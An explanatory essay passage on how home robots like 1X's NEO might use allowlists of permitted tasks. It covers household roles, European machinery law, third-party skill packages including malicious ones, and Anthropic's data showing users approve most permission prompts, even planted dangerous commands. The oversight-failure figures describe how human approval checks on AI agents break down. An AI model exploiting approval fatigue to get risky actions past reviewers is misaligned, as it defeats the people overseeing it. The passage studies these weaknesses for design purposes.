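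### Five cases from one home

Suppose the family in the invented kitchen buys an air fryer. The robot's manufacturer may have tested air fryers, but perhaps not this one, whose basket drops off if the robot presses a button on the handle. Somebody has to decide whether the robot may open it, fill it and switch it on. In a factory, an engineer would decide this before the new machine went into service, but the family may ask the robot to use the air fryer an hour after unpacking it.

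The family also wants help with cooking, so the robot needs a knife. An allowlist entry could permit it to cut vegetables on a board while nobody is within reach. In a small kitchen, somebody often is within reach, so the robot would keep stopping until the family loosened the condition. BMW could put up a partition to separate people from the robot, but few families would want one in front of the worktop.

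Children can give a robot orders too. The product page for 1X's *NEO*, a humanoid for the home, gives "Get the door" as an example of something an owner might say. If a six-year-old says it while a stranger is outside, the action, the object and the place may all be on the list. The entry therefore also has to specify who may ask, and the robot has to recognise voices or faces, which it can get wrong.

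Guests need some access, but less than residents. For example, a babysitter may want the robot to warm some milk. A permission that expires when the babysitter goes home would work well, but the parents would need to create it before they go out.

The hardest case is the carer's. An older man with early dementia owns the robot and asks it to bring his car keys, but his carer has told it not to. If the robot obeys him, he may drive when he shouldn't. If it obeys her, it keeps his property from him in his own home. A hospital has procedures for deciding such questions and recording who decided. In the man's home, the robot will follow whoever controls the account, who may be neither of them. 1X says an owner can pilot NEO from anywhere in the world with a phone app and a virtual-reality headset. If the man's daughter had bought a robot like this, she could move it around his flat from another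 country.

A family could write down its decisions in a table like this one, which is only an illustration:

| Request | Resident | Child | Guest | Carer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fetch a glass of water | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| open the front door | yes | no | no | yes |
| fetch medicine | their own | no | no | as the care plan says |
| add an entry to the list | yes | no | no | undecided |

An allowlist with 300 entries and separate permissions for four kinds of people requires 1,200 decisions. Sensible defaults from the manufacturer could settle most of them, but not those that depend on knowing the family.

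### What current home robots may do

A robot vacuum cleaner hardly needs an allowlist, because its hardware only lets it drive, vacuum, return to its dock and, in some models, mop. The restrictions owners add are mostly prohibitions, such as areas on a map that the machine must avoid.

Humanoids have no such natural limit. 1X opened orders for its humanoid, NEO, in October 2025 at 20,000 dollars. In *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) say it can fold laundry, organise shelves and tidy, and promise that it will open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off lights from the first day. If NEO doesn't know a chore, the owner can book a 1X Expert, an employee who guides the robot remotely.

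Several of the restrictions on NEO are prohibitions. Sleeper (2024) explained in *Cooking With NEO Beta and Nick DiGiovanni* that NEO would not cook for its first users, because 1X wanted it to gain experience with safer tasks before handling sharp or hot objects. According to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, says NEO can't pick up anything hot, sharp or too heavy. The limit on hot things is probably a choice as well as a weakness, because an earlier model, NEO Beta, cooked a steak in Sleeper's video while a person controlled it.

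| Restriction on NEO | Kind | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| no cooking at first | prohibition | 1X |
| nothing hot, sharp or too heavy | prohibition | 1X |
| rooms it must not enter | prohibition | owner |
| times when a remote operator may connect | allowlist | owner |
| chores it can do alone | list of abilities, resembling an allowlist | 1X |

The rule on remote access is truly default-deny. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* (2026), a Czech report on the robot NEO, describes how the owner schedules a session and then admits the operator by voice or phone. Lights on the robot's head change colour while the operator is connected.

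The list of chores is less clear. OODA Loop's *1x neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* notes that 1X had not specified which functions would work without human help. In a Wall Street Journal test that Fortune (2026) describes, NEO performed none of its tasks autonomously. A buyer therefore can't check the list before ordering, and a chore may be missing because NEO hasn't learned it yet, not because anyone judged it too dangerous.

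That distinction matters more as the robot improves. 1X says that its newer world model, which generates a video of the task and derives movements from it, generalises to objects, motions and tasks it has not practised. SMARTmania reports that the model still had trouble with pouring and needed 12 seconds of computation to plan five seconds of movement. NEO's unfamiliar chores now go to a person. If the model works as 1X hopes, few chores will be unfamiliar to NEO, and that limit will disappear unless 1X replaces it with a written one.

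Until then, the remote operator judges unfamiliar situations, which neither a list nor a language model can do reliably. The operator may still not know that the old envelope on the table matters to somebody. Using a remote operator also puts the household's privacy at risk. SMARTmania reports that in 2020 development versions of a Roomba vacuum cleaner photographed testers' homes, and that workers hired to label the pictures shared some in closed social media groups, including one of a woman on a toilet.

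Off-limits rooms reduce that exposure. Ynetnews' *NEO* describes them as places the robot may not enter under remote control, while SMARTmania says the robot will not enter them at all. If SMARTmania is right, the robot can't clean a bathroom that its owner has made off-limits to keep the camera out.

Relying permanently on remote operators to handle refused requests would be expensive. In the earlier model, a robot with 1,000 tasks on its list refuses 4.7 requests a day. If an operator took over for 20 minutes each time, one home would need about 47 hours of operator time a month. 1X plans to charge subscribers 499 dollars a month. Even if all of that went to the operator, it would pay less than 11 dollars an hour, with nothing left to cover the robot.

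### Intended use in law and standards

In European machinery law, a machine's intended use is something like a written allowlist. It means use that follows the manufacturer's instructions. The manufacturer must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that departs from the instructions but results from readily predictable human behaviour. ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety, uses the two terms in much the same way, and ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, builds on ISO 12100.

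A dishwasher's instructions can describe its intended use in a paragraph, but the instructions for a robot that accepts any spoken request would have to describe every job, or else define the intended use so broadly that nobody could assess its risks. A short list of approved tasks makes the assessment manageable. Printing the list in the manual isn't enough, because people will predictably ask a robot with hands to do unlisted tasks such as frying chips, and the manufacturer has to deal with those requests too. One way is to add a gate that refuses unlisted tasks, which also works when the user hasn't read the manual.

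These rules were changing in 2026. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, a revision of the 2014 edition of ISO 13482, was a final draft awaiting formal approval by mid-2026. It covers robots in personal and commercial use, including the conditions for physical contact with people, but not industrial or medical applications. A catalogue entry for the draft lists both the EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 and its Machinery Regulation of 2023 as related legislation. The Directive still applies in December 2026, and the Regulation is due to replace it in January 2027.

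### Updates, packages and demonstrations

The manufacturer is the obvious candidate to extend a list. A task that one family wants once every 16 months comes up about 20 times a day among 10,000 families, so the manufacturer can justify testing it properly. Jang and colleagues promise that NEO will gain abilities with every software update.

A manufacturer's list works for mugs and dishwashers, which most homes have, but not for the biscuit tin that holds a grandmother's ashes. An update can also change what the robot may do without anyone in the home agreeing to it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar change in software. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on individual and team plans replaced most requests for the user's approval with an automated check, unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another setting. For large organisations,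 the change was optional at first so that administrators had time to review it. A household has no administrator to review updates, so its robot would probably get the new default on the first day.

Skill packages from other developers, like those AEROS can install, would extend the list faster. Software agents already have marketplaces for such packages, and *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports that they offer over a million skills. At ten minutes each, checking a million skills would take one person about 90 years of full-time work. In February 2026, the security service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills.

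Pirch and colleagues also point out that a skill for a software agent generally describes how to reach a goal, although people tend to assume it contains a fixed sequence of actions. The language model chooses the actions while it works, so the same skill can lead to different actions in a different context or with a different model. If robot packages took this form, a reviewer who approved the "water the plants" package would not know which bottle the robot would pick up. A package with a fixed routine is easier to approve, but it will fail in more homes.

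A resident could also extend the list by showing the robot what to do. This takes no technical knowledge, and the robot sees the household's own cupboard and butter dish. But one demonstration could be interpreted as many different permissions. If a resident moves a blue mug from the table to the shelf, the new entry could cover that mug, all mugs, or anything with a handle. The resident may also have pushed a lit candle aside without meaning to teach the robot to move candles. Somebody has to choose the scope of the entry and delete any actions recorded by accident, as with the permissions that the ROS tools record.

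With NEO, the person demonstrating may be a 1X employee who has never been to the house. SMARTmania reports that each expert session also improves NEO's base model, unless the owner has refused to share data. Robots in many other homes can then gain an ability that an operator demonstrated in one home, even though nobody in those other homes has approved it.

### When people approve nearly everything

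The remaining way to extend a list is to let the robot ask a resident about each unlisted action. Then no one has to anticipate the butter dish, and the list should gradually come to fit the home. This is safe only if people refuse the harmful requests.

The best-known figure on whether people review requests carefully before approving them comes from programmers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, and this is the basis for Chen and Lin's remark that users of terminal agents approve nearly every request. Anthropic attributes the rate to approval fatigue, meaning that people who click "approve" many times a day stop paying close attention. In August 2026 it gave the rate as 97 percent.

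These percentages alone don't prove carelessness, because a careful reader would approve 97 percent of the requests if 97 percent were harmless. A better test is whether people notice a dangerous request. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of these commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

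So the ask-first category permitted more than 86 percent of the actions it was meant to stop. Chen and Lin write that such a category "largely regresses into an allowlist", meaning that the agent may do nearly everything in it. This reverses the robot's default, because an action on neither list usually goes ahead, as it would under a denylist, though after a short delay while someone clicks to approve it.

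The effect can also become permanent. By June 2026, 62 percent of Claude Code users had either chosen "don't ask again" for terminal commands or used the mode that skips permission checks. Almost half had written their own rules allowing certain commands, and many of those rules covered interpreters such as Python, which can run any program. In a home, each time someone chose "always allow" to stop being asked, they would add an untested entry to the standing list.

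Suppose the robot asks residents about each of the 4.7 unlisted requests it gets a day instead of refusing, and that one in 200 is harmful. Residents would review about 1,700 requests a year, 8 or 9 of them harmful. If they did no better than Anthropic's testers, they would approve 7 of the harmful ones.

Residents might do better than the testers, who were working on code that wasn't theirs and judging terminal commands, which are harder to understand than "put the kettle on the sofa". The robot's questions would also be spread over weeks, which could reduce fatigue. But a resident may be busy bathing a child when the robot asks, or the child may answer for them. Anthropic also had a reason to publish unflattering figures about human approval, because it was replacing that approval with its own classifier, which blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands.

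Its figures also suggest how a robot should ask. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for a whole job, against 3 percent of single requests. Some of them probably just wanted a different plan, but they must at least have read the plan they rejected. A robot might therefore describe the whole job once, in a sentence or two, instead of asking about each step. It might also let residents approve an action for one occasion only, as phones do with some app permissions, so that they would not have to choose between a permanent entry and another refusal.

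### Starting narrow and extending on evidence

These problems do not rule out allowlists at home. A careful manufacturer could begin with the hundred most common tasks, which made up about half of all requests in the earlier model, and sell the robot for those tasks. With the owners' consent, the manufacturer could then record which requests the robot refused, test the most common ones and add those that passed to the list.

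The first trials could take place in the homes of people who understand the risks. SMARTmania reports that 1X gave robots from the first weeks of production to its own employees to try at home. Reviewers need 3,000 harmless attempts at a skill to show that its rate of harm is below 1 in 1,000. A fleet in 1,000 homes could make that many attempts in three days if each home used the skill once a day.

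Objects found in only one home need a different method. A resident could point to a butter dish and tell the robot to treat it as a food container, without writing any rules. The robot would then apply the limits on force, tilt and place that the manufacturer has already tested for food containers. For dangerous categories such as medicine, the robot could require a second person to agree.

The robot could then ask questions only rarely. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the current project without the classifier checking, because reading changes nothing and people can review and undo the edits. A home robot could similarly move cushions and plastic toys freely, and ask only about actions that nobody can undo, such as throwing things away. But fewer actions are reversible in a home than in a software project, and some that seem reversible are not, such as putting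 a toy where someone trips over it.

There is some evidence that a short list of chores can transfer between homes, so a manufacturer may not need to write a separate list for each one. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* describes a test by the company Figure, whose humanoid robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes that its model, Helix 2.5, had no data from. It completed 56 percent of the tasks, compared with 9 percent for a version without pretraining on the company's data about human behaviour. These are Figure's own results, the robot is not on sale, and its success rate is far too low for everyday use. A single entry on the list can also permit a lot, since a robot allowed to tidy will put scattered objects in a basket, and in some homes those objects will include a hearing aid.

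Evidence for extending the list comes mostly from ordinary days, so it can miss rare dangers. If a toddler is nearby in one attempt in 100, only 30 of the 3,000 harmless attempts took place near one. Even with no accidents in those 30, the true rate of harm with a toddler present could be nearly 10 percent. Attackers are rarer still, and a fleet could run for a year without meeting one. The manufacturer would have to stage both situations, which again requires imagining what could go wrong.

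Lists that grow on evidence also rarely shrink. Old entries remain after the family sells the air fryer or the baby learns to walk. The manufacturer could make entries lapse after six months without use. But in the earlier model of requests, the family asks for each task beyond about the 370th most common less than once in six months on average, so entries for these rarer tasks would keep lapsing and the robot would have to ask for permission again.

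None of this helps with the man and his car keys. The robot can fetch keys safely every time, so a record of successful trials would support adding the task to the list. But the family would still have to decide whose order counts.
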